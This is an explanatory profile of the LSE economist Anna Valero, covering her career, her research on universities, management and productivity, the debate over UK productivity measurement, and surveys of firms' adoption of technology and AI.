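# Anna Valero: career, research and policy advice on productivity and innovation

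## Career and current position

Anna Valero is an economist at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She studies why some firms and regions are more productive per hour of work than others, and what governments might do about the gap. She is a Professor in Practice at LSE's Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), where she directs the research programme on growth. She is also deputy director of the Programme on Innovation and Diffusion (POID), another LSE research group, and an associate of the Grantham Research Institute on Climate Change and the Environment. Between 2024 and 2026 she advised the UK Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, first as a member of the Council of Economic Advisers and then on industrial strategy.

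Her Centre for Economic Performance staff profile, *Anna Valero*, lists four areas of current research: industrial strategy, innovation and its spread, the economic opportunities in the move to net zero emissions, and the effect of universities on the firms and regions around them. Her work on industrial strategy looks at where the UK has a comparative advantage and what policy for those sectors should look like. All four areas relate to productivity.

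### Productivity, innovation, diffusion and human capital

Labour productivity is output divided by labour input. Economists measure the input as either the number of workers or the hours they work, and the two measures can give different results. If a bakery has ten staff who each work 40 hours a week, and its bread sells for £12,000 a week more than the ingredients cost, its weekly output is £1,200 per worker, or £30 per hour. If five of the staff cut their hours to 20 and everyone keeps baking at the same pace, weekly output falls to £9,000. Output per worker drops to £900, but output per hour is still £30.

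Much of Valero's work starts from the UK's poor productivity record. *Productivity*, an overview by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes government research money, dates the stagnation from 2007. UKRI estimates that the economy would now be about £300 billion larger if productivity had kept to its earlier trend. It also cites estimates that UK productivity is up to 20% below that of countries such as France, Germany and the US. The £300 billion figure depends on the strong assumption that the old trend could have continued. According to POID's *Research*, productivity growth slowed dramatically across the rich countries of the OECD after the financial crisis of 2008-09, so British policy alone can hardly account for the whole loss.

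Innovation is the creation of products, processes or practices that are new to the world or new to a firm. Diffusion is the spread of existing technologies and practices from the firms that first use them to the rest. An economist would care about diffusion as much as innovation because it can produce most of the gain. For example, suppose a town has ten identical bakeries that each make £30 an hour. If one installs a new kind of oven and starts making £35 an hour, the town's average rises to £30.50. If the other nine buy the same oven, the average reaches £35.

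The two definitions overlap. The second bakery's oven is new to that bakery, so buying it is both innovation, on the wide definition, and diffusion. POID avoids the overlap by using "innovation" only for ideas that are new to the world. According to POID, a country in the early stages of development grows mainly by catching up through diffusion, while an advanced one like the UK also has to innovate at the frontier.

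Human capital means workers' skills and knowledge, which researchers often measure by education, such as the share of a firm's staff with degrees. Valero studies it as a possible explanation of why new technologies and good management reach some firms and not others, since equipment doesn't raise output if none of the staff can operate it.

### From Deloitte to LSE

Valero started her career in audit and economic consulting at the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. She qualified there as a chartered accountant and became a manager in the economic consulting practice. According to *Dr Anna Valero*, a biography from the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) in Cambridge, she advised clients in telecoms, media and utilities on economic and regulatory questions. Her accounting training presumably helps with business microdata (records on individual firms), which she later listed among her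 research interests as an academic.

She completed a PhD in economics at LSE in 2018 under the surname Sivropoulos-Valero, which still appears in library records and some LSE web addresses. Her thesis, *Essays on skills, management and productivity* (Sivropoulos-Valero, 2018), contains four studies. One examined whether regions grow richer as they gain universities, using data on 1,500 regions in 78 countries. Another followed UK firms as nearby universities expanded. A third compared the management of manufacturing firms near universities with that of firms farther away, across 19 countries. The last set out ten facts about economic differences within the UK for people designing industrial strategy. Two of the studies became journal articles, in 2019 and 2020. Her supervisor was John Van Reenen, an LSE economist known for his research on management and innovation, whose curriculum vitae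 lists her among his former doctoral students (Van Reenen, 2023).

After her doctorate, Valero held an Innovation Fellowship from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the part of UKRI that funds social science, and completed it in 2021. *Anna Valero*, a profile from roughly this period by the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy (CCCEP), lists her as a Senior Policy Fellow at CEP. She then became a Distinguished Policy Fellow, the title she held when she joined the Treasury's Council of Economic Advisers. LSE's *Dr Anna Valero* records that she took a leave of absence from the university to join the council. Her second Treasury post was part-time.

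LSE probably made her latest change of title, from Distinguished Policy Fellow to Professor in Practice, between 23 October 2025 and 19 January 2026. LSE (2025) and the Treasury both used the earlier title when they announced her second Treasury appointment in October. The Grantham Research Institute's *Anna Valero* (2020), a profile last revised on 19 January, gives the new one. The change may have come earlier if the October announcements were out of date.

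Valero gained a second professorship in practice in May 2026, at LSE's new Global School of Sustainability. LSE's *Spencer Dale and Anna Valero join the Global School of Sustainability* (2026) announced her appointment alongside that of Dale, a former chief economist of both the Bank of England and the oil company bp. Her role is to help build up the school's work on industrial strategy and innovation. She said on joining that effective industrial strategies are at the heart of raising productivity growth, creating good jobs and meeting sustainability goals, which is the position she has argued for in most of her policy writing.

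She is also a research affiliate of the Hellenic Observatory, LSE's centre for research on contemporary Greece and Cyprus. The Royal Economic Society, a membership body for economists, elected her to its Council for 2024-2029. The Council supervises the society's activities and takes its main decisions (University of Warwick, *Professor Sonia Bhalotra elected as Royal Economic Society Council member*, 2024). Van Reenen sat on the Council from 2013 to 2019.

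### CEP and POID

Richard Layard, an LSE economist, founded CEP in 1990. Stephen Machin, its director, now leads it with Henry Overman. Its members come from LSE and other universities in the UK and abroad, and they mostly test economic ideas on data about firms, workers, schools and places. In an announcement of new funding, LSE says the centre was instrumental in introducing the national minimum wage and widening access to psychological therapies. This is the university's own account, and it would need to be checked against other sources.

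In March 2025 the ESRC awarded CEP £9.2 million for the five years from October 2025. The money supports 85 related projects in eight programmes: labour, education, wellbeing, growth, the green transition, neighbourhoods, urban economics and trade.

Valero directs the growth programme at the Centre for Economic Performance. The centre's *Growth* describes the programme's subject as the determinants of productivity and innovation. Possible determinants include new technologies, management practices, investment, research and development, skills, competition, the regulation of product and labour markets, and "business dynamism", the rate at which firms start up, grow, shrink and close. The programme also aims to turn findings into practical policy, which helps to explain why Valero spent two years advising a Chancellor.

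POID is younger and narrower. LSE (2020) announced it in August 2020, with £4 million from the ESRC and £1 million from the university, and its core funding began that September. It was founded on the argument in the bakery example, that productivity growth ultimately depends on new ideas and how far they spread. POID researchers study both "hard" innovation, such as information technology and artificial intelligence, and "soft" innovation, such as a change in how a firm sets targets or promotes people. Van Reenen directs the programme. POID's *People* lists Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and Christopher Pissarides among its senior members, so a good part of the group is made up of well-known economists whose main jobs are elsewhere. At the same time, the ESRC funded a much larger Productivity Institute at the University of Manchester with £32 million. POID is independent of that institute,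 but the two are meant to complement each other.

The ESRC's 60-month grant to POID would have ended in August 2025, but the programme has continued. POID's staff list gives Valero's title as Professor in Practice, which she did not hold in October 2025, so someone has updated the list since the grant ended. How POID is now funded is less clear. UKRI's overview of productivity research, revised in May 2026, still gives the original 60 months for POID and lists no successor grant. The new award to CEP covers growth research, but LSE did not mention POID when announcing it. Project grants are another possible source. One POID economist also works for Productive and Inclusive Net Zero (PRINZ), a project for which the ESRC gave Imperial College London almost £2 million in 2022, although that grant was for only 36 months.

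Valero's two posts overlap a good deal. She leads the growth programme and is Van Reenen's deputy in POID. Van Reenen is also an associate of the growth programme, as is Ralf Martin, an Imperial College economist and senior member of POID. The same research often comes out under both names. For example, Valero's 2021 article on education and management practices first circulated as both CEP discussion paper 1767 and POID discussion paper 7. POID can be thought of as a specialised programme on new ideas and their spread, with its own launch grant, alongside the broader growth programme.

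### John Van Reenen and other co-authors

Van Reenen has been Valero's most important collaborator. He directed CEP from 2003 to 2016, spent four years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and returned to LSE in 2020 to set up POID. He researches how well firms are managed, what leads people and companies to invent, and why a few very large firms have pulled away from the rest. He also has long experience of government, including a year as a policy adviser in Downing Street from 1999 to 2000.

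Van Reenen and Valero were writing together well before she finished her doctorate. In 2012 they published an article with Dan Corry on the UK economy's performance under the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010. In 2019 they published the study of universities and regional growth and wrote a paper on investment and productivity policy for CEP's general election series. More recently, they have argued for green industrial policy as part of a UK growth strategy. Van Reenen has been her doctoral supervisor, her co-author and the director of a programme in which she is deputy. His agreement with one of her findings is therefore not independent evidence for it, although such overlapping roles are common enough in economics and not improper.

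Her other regular co-authors include Andy Feng and Sandra McNally, who have worked with her on skills and management. Feng, another former student of Van Reenen's who went on to the Singapore civil service, wrote the study of manufacturers and universities with her. McNally, an education economist, worked with her on a study of whether management practices matter in further education colleges and a report on how a skills strategy should fit into an economic strategy.

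The largest group works on clean technology and growth. Valero, Martin, Arjun Shah and Dennis Verhoeven have studied how scientific research benefits firms other than those that pay for it, and which clean technologies the UK is well placed to develop. She has written with Esin Serin and Pia Andres about particular industries, including carbon capture and tidal power. The climate economist Nicholas Stern co-wrote a 2021 article with her about innovation and the transition to net zero, as well as several reports addressed to the government.

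Valero's main partners on her surveys of technology adoption in UK firms have been Juliana Oliveira-Cunha, Capucine Riom and, on the latest round, Bruno Serra-Lorenzo. CEP runs the surveys with the Confederation of British Industry. Oliveira-Cunha also worked with Valero, Mirko Draca, Viet Nguyen-Tien and others on a 2024 paper about the role of human capital, particularly scientific and technical skills, in technology adoption.

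## Statistical studies of universities, management and national productivity

### Universities and regional income

Valero's thesis included a study of universities and regional growth, which she and Van Reenen published as *The Economic Impact of Universities* (2019). They matched the locations and founding dates of nearly 15,000 universities, drawn from UNESCO source materials, to regional income figures for 1950 to 2010.

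Simply comparing regions that have many universities with regions that have few would be close to useless. London has a lot of universities, but it is rich for many other reasons too. Valero and Van Reenen instead looked at how each region changed over time. In simplified form, they estimated:

growth in income per head = α × earlier growth in universities + other factors

The other factors include population and the region's own long-run trend. The estimate of α was about 0.04, so a region with 10% more universities per head later had about 0.4% higher income per head. For a region with ten universities and an income of £30,000 per head, opening an eleventh would imply a gain of about £120 per person. The paper reports that doubling the number of universities is associated with 4% higher income per head. Neighbouring regions also seemed to benefit.

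The study then tested several explanations. Local spending by universities, their staff and their students didn't account for the result. The graduates universities supply and the patents they help produce explained part of the effect, but not a large part. Regions with a longer university history also had stronger support for democracy than other regions of the same country, which may matter for growth in the very long run. Most of the relationship remains unexplained.

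Reverse causation is hard to exclude, because a region that is getting richer can afford more universities and its employers want more graduates. The study partly deals with this by relating income to earlier university openings and allowing for regional trends. However, a government might open a university in a town because it expects the town to boom, so the university could come first without causing the growth. Ruling this out would require universities whose locations were unrelated to growth prospects, and the study had no such natural experiment. Counting universities is also crude, because a small teaching college counts as much as a large research university. This probably lowers the estimate, while governments' choice of locations probably raises it, so it's unclear whether 4% is too high or too low.

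### Graduates and management

Feng and Valero examined one of those channels, the supply of graduates, in *Skill-Biased Management* (2020). They used the World Management Survey, in which interviewers ask plant managers how the firm monitors production, sets targets and handles staff, and then score the answers. Feng and Valero then measured each manufacturing firm's distance from the nearest university.

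Firms farther from a university employed fewer graduates and had worse management scores, even after the authors controlled for many other differences between firms and places. The authors argue that good management and skilled workers are complements, so each is worth more to a firm that has the other. For example, a target system is of little use if workers can't interpret the figures. Where graduates are scarce, they cost more relative to other workers, so firms hire fewer of them and gain less from modern management. Regional wage data were consistent with this explanation.

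This is still a comparison between places. Well-run firms may choose to locate near universities, and universities tend to be in cities with other advantages. *Which types of education raise firm productivity?*, a later CEP paper by Hall, linked LinkedIn records to the accounts of more than 20,000 UK firms. For the firms that also appear in the World Management Survey, workforce education accounted for around a quarter of the correlation between management practices and productivity. If that is right, skills are an important part of why well-managed firms are more productive, but most of the advantage comes from something else.

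### Two counts of UK workers

Valero's most disputed statistical work is on the productivity of the UK as a whole. Any error in counting the country's workers causes an error in the estimate of its productivity.

The UK has two main ways to count workers. For the Labour Force Survey (LFS), interviewers ask a sample of households who works and for how long, and statisticians scale the answers up to the whole population. Response rates fell so far that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey in October 2023 and reweighted it before bringing it back. Real Time Information (RTI), the payroll records that employers send to the tax authority, HMRC, covers nearly all employees but excludes the self-employed and doesn't record actual hours. In August 2024 the ONS began publishing a second productivity measure based on RTI, at first as an experiment (ONS, 2026).

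*UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) compares employee numbers in the LFS and RTI. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of employees rose by 377,000 in the LFS but fell by 133,000 in RTI, a difference of about half a million.

The authors kept the official figure for output and replaced the survey's count of employees with the payroll count. They still had to take the self-employed from the LFS. Jun Du, in *The boom in the denominator*, quotes the two figures needed to reproduce their result: output rose 2.1% over the six quarters and labour input fell 0.3%. On the LFS, labour input rose 1.8%. The growth in output per worker is then:

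- **Using RTI:** 1.021 / 0.997 = 1.024, a rise of 2.4%
- **Using the LFS:** 1.021 / 1.018 = 1.003, a rise of 0.3%

Over the six quarters, productivity grew by about 1.6% a year on the RTI figures and about 0.2% a year on the LFS figures. In an August update, Barbas and colleagues added one more quarter. Productivity had then risen 2.8% since the third quarter of 2024 on the RTI figures, still about 1.6% a year, and 0.3% on the LFS figures.

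The sources disagree partly because the ONS has been repairing the survey. Since January 2024 it has enlarged the sample, offered people incentives to respond and brought back face-to-face interviews. According to the ONS's *Productivity flash estimate and overview, UK* (2026), these changes have led more people with jobs to respond. If a town has 1,000 workers throughout, and the survey's estimate rises from 960 to 990 as more of them respond, employment appears to grow by about 3% and productivity appears to fall, although nothing in the town has changed.

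The opposite should have happened while the survey was getting worse. It would have missed more workers, making productivity growth look too high, and the ONS's figures fit this. In 2024, output per worker was 2.4% above its 2019 level on the LFS but only 1.5% above it on RTI. By the second quarter of 2026, the LFS figure was 2.3% and the RTI figure had risen to 4.6%.

Repairs to the survey probably don't fully explain the difference between the two sources. If the LFS had only undercounted workers after 2019 and then corrected the undercount, the sources would agree over the period as a whole, but they still differ by more than two percentage points. The survey may already have been missing workers in 2019, or the sources may cover somewhat different people. Barbas and colleagues accept that differences in definition and coverage could matter in principle, but attribute the gap to the survey's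 sampling problems. The payroll count is the better guide to employees. The ONS reached the same view and recommended the RTI measure until it had a better one.

### Whether firms have improved

Du, managing director of the Productivity Institute, agrees that RTI is the right source for now but objects to what people infer from it. Over the two years to the second quarter of 2026, GDP grew by 1.3% a year, slower than the 2.0% a year of 2016 to 2019. Measured productivity picked up because hours worked almost stopped growing. Du argues that the pickup doesn't show any improvement in what firms can do.

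Suppose a town has two bakeries with ten staff each. One makes £40 an hour per worker and the other £20, so the average is £30. The weaker bakery closes, and four of its staff move to the stronger one, which still makes £40 per worker. The town's average rises to £40, but neither bakery has improved, six people have lost their jobs and total output has fallen from £600 to £560 an hour.

UK output has risen, so the country is not in the position of this town, but a milder version of the same process could be under way. Du points out that 14% of firms closed in 2024 while new firms amounted to 12.6%, the second year in which closures were ahead. Du also notes that fewer jobs than usual were moving between firms. This seems to me the weaker part of the argument, 

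since a shake-out of weak firms large enough to move the national average would need a lot of jobs to move or disappear.

The most detailed test of the shake-out explanation comes from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (Pittaway and Hunsaker, 2026) splits productivity growth into growth within 19 sectors and the effect of work moving between them. Almost all of the growth was within sectors, and 12 of the 19 contributed. Hospitality, which many people expected to shrink after the government raised employer National Insurance and the minimum wage in April 2025, had 6.6% of employee jobs, the same share as in the late 2010s. Across about 400 occupations, jobs grew in the year to April 2025 by 3.4% in those that paid below the median and by 1.4% in those that paid above it.

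The Spectator Australia took the opposite view, citing the loss since June 2024 of 131,000 employee jobs in retail and wholesale and 93,000 in hospitality. Van Reenen replied that the fall in low-paid jobs wasn't the main explanation and that "a chunk of this appears to be real". Rough arithmetic supports him. Together, the lost jobs equal about 0.7% of the UK's 34 million workers. Even if each produced only half the national average, losing them would raise average output per worker by about 0.3%, a small part of the 2.8% rise.

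But this doesn't answer Du's objection. Both bakeries in the example are in the same sector and employ people in the same occupations, so the closure would look like growth within the sector. The occupational figures also end in April 2025, just as the tax and wage rises took effect. Separating the two explanations would require records on individual firms.

Barbas and colleagues did their own check using earnings data, which Du calls the strongest evidence on the other side. If workers are producing more, employers should be able to pay them more, and earnings data don't depend on the disputed count of workers. They found that several inflation-adjusted measures of pay, including median hourly pay excluding overtime, had risen alongside the RTI productivity series.

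Du replies that pay statistics can rise for the same reason as productivity statistics. If five workers earn £10, £12, £15, £20 and £30 an hour, their median pay is £15. If the lowest-paid worker loses their job, the median rises to £17.50, although nobody has had a pay rise. Pittaway and Hunsaker found that real hourly pay rose 2.3% in the year to April 2025, and that essentially all of the rise came from higher pay within occupations. This is evidence against Du's explanation for the first part of the period, but that explanation remains possible for the period since then.

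### The Resolution Foundation's estimate and AI

Pittaway and Hunsaker estimate slower productivity growth, of 1.1% a year per hour worked over the two years to the second quarter of 2026. They also used RTI for employees, but took data on the self-employed from tax returns. Both estimates depend mainly on the same payroll records, so theirs does not independently confirm the LSE one.

Measuring per hour explains only a little of the difference, because their figure per job is 1.3% a year. The averaging method also matters, as the Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* pointed out. Barbas and colleagues measured growth from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of their period and converted it to an annual rate. Pittaway and Hunsaker averaged eight year-on-year growth rates, the first of which compares the third quarter of 2024 with the same quarter of 2023, so their average includes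 some growth from before the LSE starting point.

They also asked whether slower hiring could explain the pickup. Going by the UK's past record, slower growth in hours would explain only about a sixth of it. Investment had been flat at 19% of GDP, so extra equipment was an unlikely cause too. That leaves total factor productivity, the part of growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. Because it's a residual, attributing the pickup to it doesn't explain much about the cause.

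Pittaway and Hunsaker thought it premature to credit AI with the growth. Only about one firm in twenty was using AI extensively. The information and communication sector contributed most to growth, at 0.5 percentage points a year, but it had already contributed 0.4 points a year in 2016 to 2019, before the current AI tools existed. This is evidence against an AI boom as the main cause of the growth up to mid-2026, though AI may have had a smaller effect. Barbas and colleagues don't mention AI in the abstract of either version of their paper. They attribute the gap between the two productivity series to labour input, which is a claim about measurement and not about what caused the growth.

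### The new official measure

Du raised a second problem, about hours. The RTI measure corrects the number of workers, but any figure per hour still depends on average hours from the LFS. HMRC has dropped a plan to make employers report detailed hours, so payroll records won't provide that data.

The ONS published a different solution on 17 September 2026 in *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK*. The ONS builds up labour input from separate measures of jobs, workers and hours. It adjusts explicitly for overtime, annual leave, sickness and bank holidays, and checks hours against what employers report. The old method relied on people's own reports of the hours they had worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that this had increasingly overestimated average hours and so underestimated productivity growth.

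The component approach became the headline measure on 17 November. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) set out the quarterly results in *Q3 2026*. The table compares them with the ONS's August figures for the same year. Data revisions between August and November may explain some of the difference.

| Growth in the year to 2026 Q2 | LFS | RTI | Component approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
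| Output per hour | −0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The new measure supports the LSE estimate. The published growth rates imply that output per worker rose by about 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the same as in the August update. The agreement matters because Valero and Van Reenen had both advised Reeves, and their period begins in the quarter when her government took office. The choice of starting quarter makes little difference, since starting one quarter later also gives about 2.8%.

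Output per hour is much more sensitive to the starting quarter. It rose by about 5.4% from the third quarter of 2024 but only about 2.7% from the fourth, because it jumped sharply between the two. Claims about hourly productivity that depend on that one starting quarter therefore warrant caution.

The latest figures also weaken part of Du's case. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.5%, with output up 2.0% and hours down 0.5%. Most of the gain came from higher output, which grew as fast as it had in the late 2010s. One year is limited evidence, and the figures still don't show whether individual firms have improved.

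The revision goes back to 1997 and changes the productivity history that much of Valero's work starts from. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), output per hour grew by 1.0% a year between 2007 and 2019, double the earlier estimate. This moves the UK from second worst in the G7 for growth over that period to second best. Growth still slowed after 2008, but by less than economists had thought. Output per hour is still 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany than in the UK, so more of the UK's shortfall must date from before the financial crisis.

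The ONS planned to publish the first results of linking payroll records to individual survey answers in autumn 2026. These should help show how much of the gap between the LFS and RTI came from people who didn't respond. The ONS also expects to have industry figures on the new basis in spring 2027. Answering Du's question about closures requires firm-level data, and Du suggests two existing official sources, the Business Structure Database and the Annual Business Survey.

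## Evidence on how UK firms adopt technology and AI

In July 2020, July 2021 and May 2024, Valero and her CEP colleagues worked with the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a business lobby group, to survey UK firms about the technology they use. The first two surveys focused on the pandemic, and the third added detailed questions on AI.

### Adoption during the pandemic

A crisis can make firms adopt technology faster or more slowly. A shop that has to close its doors has a strong reason to start selling online, but it has less to spend because its sales are falling, and its managers may prefer to wait until they know how long the crisis will last.

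In 2020 the first effect seems to have been stronger. *The business response to Covid-19* (Riom and Valero, 2020) reported on 375 firms. According to LSE's summary, more than 60% had adopted new digital technologies between late March and the end of July, and 38% had adopted new digital capabilities such as e-commerce and cyber security.

It's harder to estimate how much of this the pandemic caused. The summary gives two earlier figures for comparison, but they are too far apart for either to be a good guide to what firms would have done in a normal year. About 13% of businesses in the official innovation survey had changed their processes over the three years to 2018, while 48% of employers in a 2011 workplace survey had introduced or upgraded technologies over two years. The better evidence is that most firms that innovated said the pandemic had prompted the change or brought it forward.

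Valero, Riom and Oliveira-Cunha surveyed 425 firms for *The business response to Covid-19 one year on* (2021), including 59 that had also answered in 2020. Between the start of the pandemic and July 2021, 75% had adopted new digital technologies, most often for remote working, and nearly 70% had adopted new management practices. Most firms said the pandemic had accelerated plans they already had. It prompted between 11% and 34% of firms to innovate, depending on the type of innovation, according to a shorter account of the results by Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha.

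Valero and colleagues compared 366 firms, holding constant their age, graduate share and several other characteristics. Firms with fewer than 50 staff were 11 percentage points less likely than larger ones to have adopted new digital technologies. Firms that had adopted some in the three years before the pandemic were 14 points more likely to adopt more. The margins of error are wide, and the size gap could plausibly be from 1 to 20 points. Still, the spread of technology narrows the gaps between firms only if those behind adopt faster than those ahead, and the opposite seems to have happened.

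In the 2020 survey, firms ranked economic uncertainty and finance as the biggest obstacles to adopting technology. In the 2021 survey, they ranked a lack of skills first, and doubts about whether the technology suited the business had become more important.

### AI in the May 2024 survey

In *What an LSE-CBI survey found about AI adoption in UK firms*, Oliveira-Cunha, Serra-Lorenzo and Valero (2024) reported that a quarter of firms had invested in AI during the 2020s and another 23% planned to. Between 65% and 70% had invested in each of four more established technologies: online sales and marketing, remote working, cloud computing and cyber security.

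Nearly 30% of firms were using or trialling AI in IT and in marketing and sales, and another 18% planned to. Around 20% were using or trialling it in core functions such as production, administration and engineering. AI was less common in transport, logistics and facilities maintenance. More firms were using or trialling AI in marketing than had invested in AI at all, probably because staff can try a chatbot without the firm spending anything.

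The survey also asked what firms wanted from AI. Around 20% said that replacing tasks previously done by people was a consideration. About twice as many cited new or improved processes, or new or improved products and services.

Firms most often said AI had had no effect so far. On workforce size, 9% reported a positive effect and 3% a negative one. Firms expected more effects over the next five to ten years. More than 40% expected AI to help turnover, profits, training and resilience, while 22% expected a positive effect on employment and 13% a negative one. Most expected no effect on jobs or weren't sure. Valero's clearest statement on AI and jobs is her conclusion with Oliveira-Cunha and colleagues that, for these firms at least, one could take "a more positive view" of what AI means for workers than the common fear of mass layoffs.

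Finance was the most common barrier to adopting digital technologies in general, named by 55% of firms. For AI, finance mattered much less and a lack of information mattered more. The researchers suggest this may be because AI applications are easily accessible. That seems plausible, since a chatbot subscription costs far less than a new warehouse system, but a manager may not know what to use it for.

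The 2024 article gives the sample as 400 firms, while the 2025 report *Innovation through crises in the 2020s* (Oliveira-Cunha, Serra-Lorenzo and Valero) gives 373. The article presented initial results, and between 374 and 396 firms answered its main questions on AI. The team probably removed some firms when cleaning the data, as it did in 2021, when it dropped duplicates and firms that skipped the core questions. The difference matters little, because even if none of the 27 missing firms had invested in AI, removing them would raise the share that had invested only from 25% to about 27%.

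According to the 2025 report's abstract, larger and more digitised firms are more likely to adopt new technologies, but this refers to the two pandemic surveys, not to AI use in 2024. The report, published in April 2025, appears to be Valero's latest publication on AI adoption, so her published views on AI and jobs are based on answers firms gave in May 2024.

### Which conclusions hold up

The sample is the most obvious weakness. In 2021 the CBI recruited 97% of the firms, and the sample over-represented larger firms and manufacturers. The CBI was again the partner in 2024, and the published figures are unweighted, so each firm counts equally, however common firms like it are in the country. For example, if a survey reached 300 large firms, of which 35% used AI, and 100 small ones, of which 15% did, the unweighted rate would be 30%. If nine in ten firms in the country were small, the true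 rate would be 17%.

Valero and colleagues tried weighting the 2021 results, which can correct for a shortage of small firms. This lowered the adoption rates for digital technologies and management practices, but the weighted figures depended heavily on 65 firms with fewer than ten staff. They also remained higher than those from an official survey of nearly 40,000 firms, although 46% of those firms answered "not sure". Weighting also can't correct for the possibility that managers interested in technology are more likely to answer a survey about it.

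For the same reason, the three surveys don't form a reliable trend. In 2021, 75% of firms said they had adopted digital technologies since the start of the pandemic, but in 2024 only about two-thirds said so. The share shouldn't have fallen, because any firm that had adopted by 2021 would still count in 2024. Most likely, different firms answered, or some had forgotten their earlier adoption.

Many of the AI percentages are also shares of almost every firm that replied, including firms with no AI. For example, 374 firms answered the question about reasons for adopting AI, but only about 190 had invested in it or planned to. If every firm that cited replacing human tasks was in that smaller group, the share was about 40% rather than 20%, so this may be a fairly common motive among firms investing in AI or planning to. On the same assumption, about 80% of the group cited better processes or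 products, so the ratio between the two reasons is still two to one.

The expectations about jobs are weaker evidence than the reasons for adoption. They count firms rather than jobs. For example, if 22 firms each hire one person and 13 each lay off two, employment falls by four. Managers may also be too optimistic, or reluctant to admit plans to cut staff. The earlier surveys give some reason to suspect optimism. In 2020, more than 70% of firms expected new technology to raise their profits, but adopters reported less favourable results a year later. The researchers cited studies of optimism bias to explain this.

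Official figures since then haven't supported the optimism about jobs. In June 2026, the ONS found that among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 6% had reduced their headcount because of AI, 1% had increased it and 63% reported no change. This reverses the balance firms reported in 2024. But the effects are still small. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey covered by IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026), 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI said it hadn't affected the size of their workforce over the past year.

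There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 2024 survey. It defined AI broadly, to include chatbots, generative AI and the analysis of documents with machine learning, so a firm with a chatbot on its website counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production line around AI. Google also paid for part of the study, alongside the ESRC. Google sells AI and would benefit from a finding that AI helps firms without harming workers. The authors disclosed this, and I see no sign that it affected the results, but it is a good reason to check them against other sources.

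The finding about information is the best supported, because it compares AI with other technologies within largely the same group of firms, which makes an unusual sample less of a problem. The ONS has also found that difficulty in identifying a use for AI is among the most common obstacles, along with cost and a lack of expertise. The finding that larger and more digitised firms adopt more also rests on comparisons within the sample, and official data show a similar size gap for AI. The claim that firms mainly want AI to improve what they do is probably right too, since about 60% of businesses using AI told the ONS they used it to improve operations. But an improved process may need fewer people, so this doesn't justify optimism about jobs. The 25% adoption rate applies only to the firms that answered, not to UK business as a whole.

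### Technical skills and the earlier wave of AI

A few hundred survey answers can't show much about how adoption differs from place to place, so *The New Wave?* (Draca, Nathan and colleagues, 2024), which Valero co-wrote, used job adverts instead. The authors searched about 60 million UK online adverts, starting in 2012, for two-word phrases associated with particular technologies. An earlier research team had chosen the phrases because they appeared both in influential patents and in companies' calls with investors. The authors treated an advert containing a phrase linked to machine learning as a sign that the employer was adopting AI.

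The method had to be corrected because it initially treated adverts for chefs and cleaners as requiring cloud computing expertise when they invited applicants to upload a CV from cloud storage.

The paper's main question is which kind of human capital goes with adoption. It compares general education, measured by the share of graduates, with skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each area, the STEM measure is the share of workers in scientific, engineering and technical occupations. In simplified form, the authors estimated:

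AI adoption in 2019 = β₁ × graduate share in 2011 + β₂ × STEM share in 2011 + other factors

They measured each variable in standard deviations, which describe how much areas typically differ from the average. Across 206 local labour markets, β₂ was about 0.35 and β₁ was close to zero. In the raw figures, an area with 6.6% of workers in STEM occupations, compared with the average of 5%, would have roughly one more AI advert per 1,000 than the average of two.

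The authors ran a similar model for the spread of personal computers up to about 2000, and found estimates of 0.27 for STEM skills and 0.15 for graduates. The evidence for their conclusion that technical skills have become much more important is weaker than they suggest, because the STEM estimates for computers and AI are well within each other's margins of error. The clearer change is that the separate link with general education disappeared for AI. It remained for cloud computing, where the estimates were 0.27 for STEM skills and 0.28 for graduates once the authors included all their controls.

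The next analysis covered 1,855 firms that posted at least 100 adverts a year on average. The share advertising for AI skills rose from 5% in 2012 to 28% in 2019. Here the STEM measure was the share of a firm's own 2012 adverts that were for STEM jobs, which averaged 33.6% in the top fifth of firms and zero in the bottom fifth. The estimated effect was 0.56, so a firm in the top fifth was about 19 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than one in the bottom fifth (0.56 × 0.336 = 0.188).

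The gap between the most STEM-intensive firms and the rest widened over the period. AI spread beyond the earliest adopters, with the top 20 firms' share of AI job adverts falling from 60% to 40%. Hiring was still very concentrated. Draca and colleagues conclude that these technologies are more likely to widen inequalities between firms and regions than to reduce them.

The authors describe their results as associations, which don't show that STEM skills cause firms to adopt AI. They measured skills years before adoption, so AI jobs in 2019 can't have attracted the scientists who were already there in 2011. They also controlled for population density, broadband and location in London, Oxford or Cambridge. But an area could have other advantages, such as a strong cluster of technology firms, that both attract scientists and encourage adoption.

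The comparison between firms is also limited because it measures both skills and AI adoption from job adverts. If one company hires programmers to build an AI system and another buys an AI accounting package without hiring anyone, both use AI, but only the first shows up as an adopter. Some of the link between STEM hiring and AI adoption could therefore come from measuring both through adverts. The authors acknowledge that hiring is only one channel for adoption and that adverts can't separate firms that develop AI from firms that use it. However, AI adverts were about twice as concentrated in a few firms as STEM adverts were, so they don't simply track STEM hiring.

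The results also predate the wide availability of generative AI. Firms then often needed specialists to build a machine-learning system, whereas an office worker can now use a chatbot with little training. I expect technical skills to matter less for adopting tools like chatbots, though perhaps still a good deal for more ambitious uses.

### AI adoption in 2026

The 2024 adoption rates are now out of date. The ONS found that 35% of businesses with at least ten staff used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Other surveys give very different figures. Technopolis, a consultancy that surveyed 3,500 businesses for the government in early 2025, found that only 16% used AI and 5% planned to. The ONS also cites surveys of senior executives that put the rate among UK firms at 71%. Davis et al. describe how central banks and university researchers ran such surveys in four countries.

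| Survey | Date | Who answered | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
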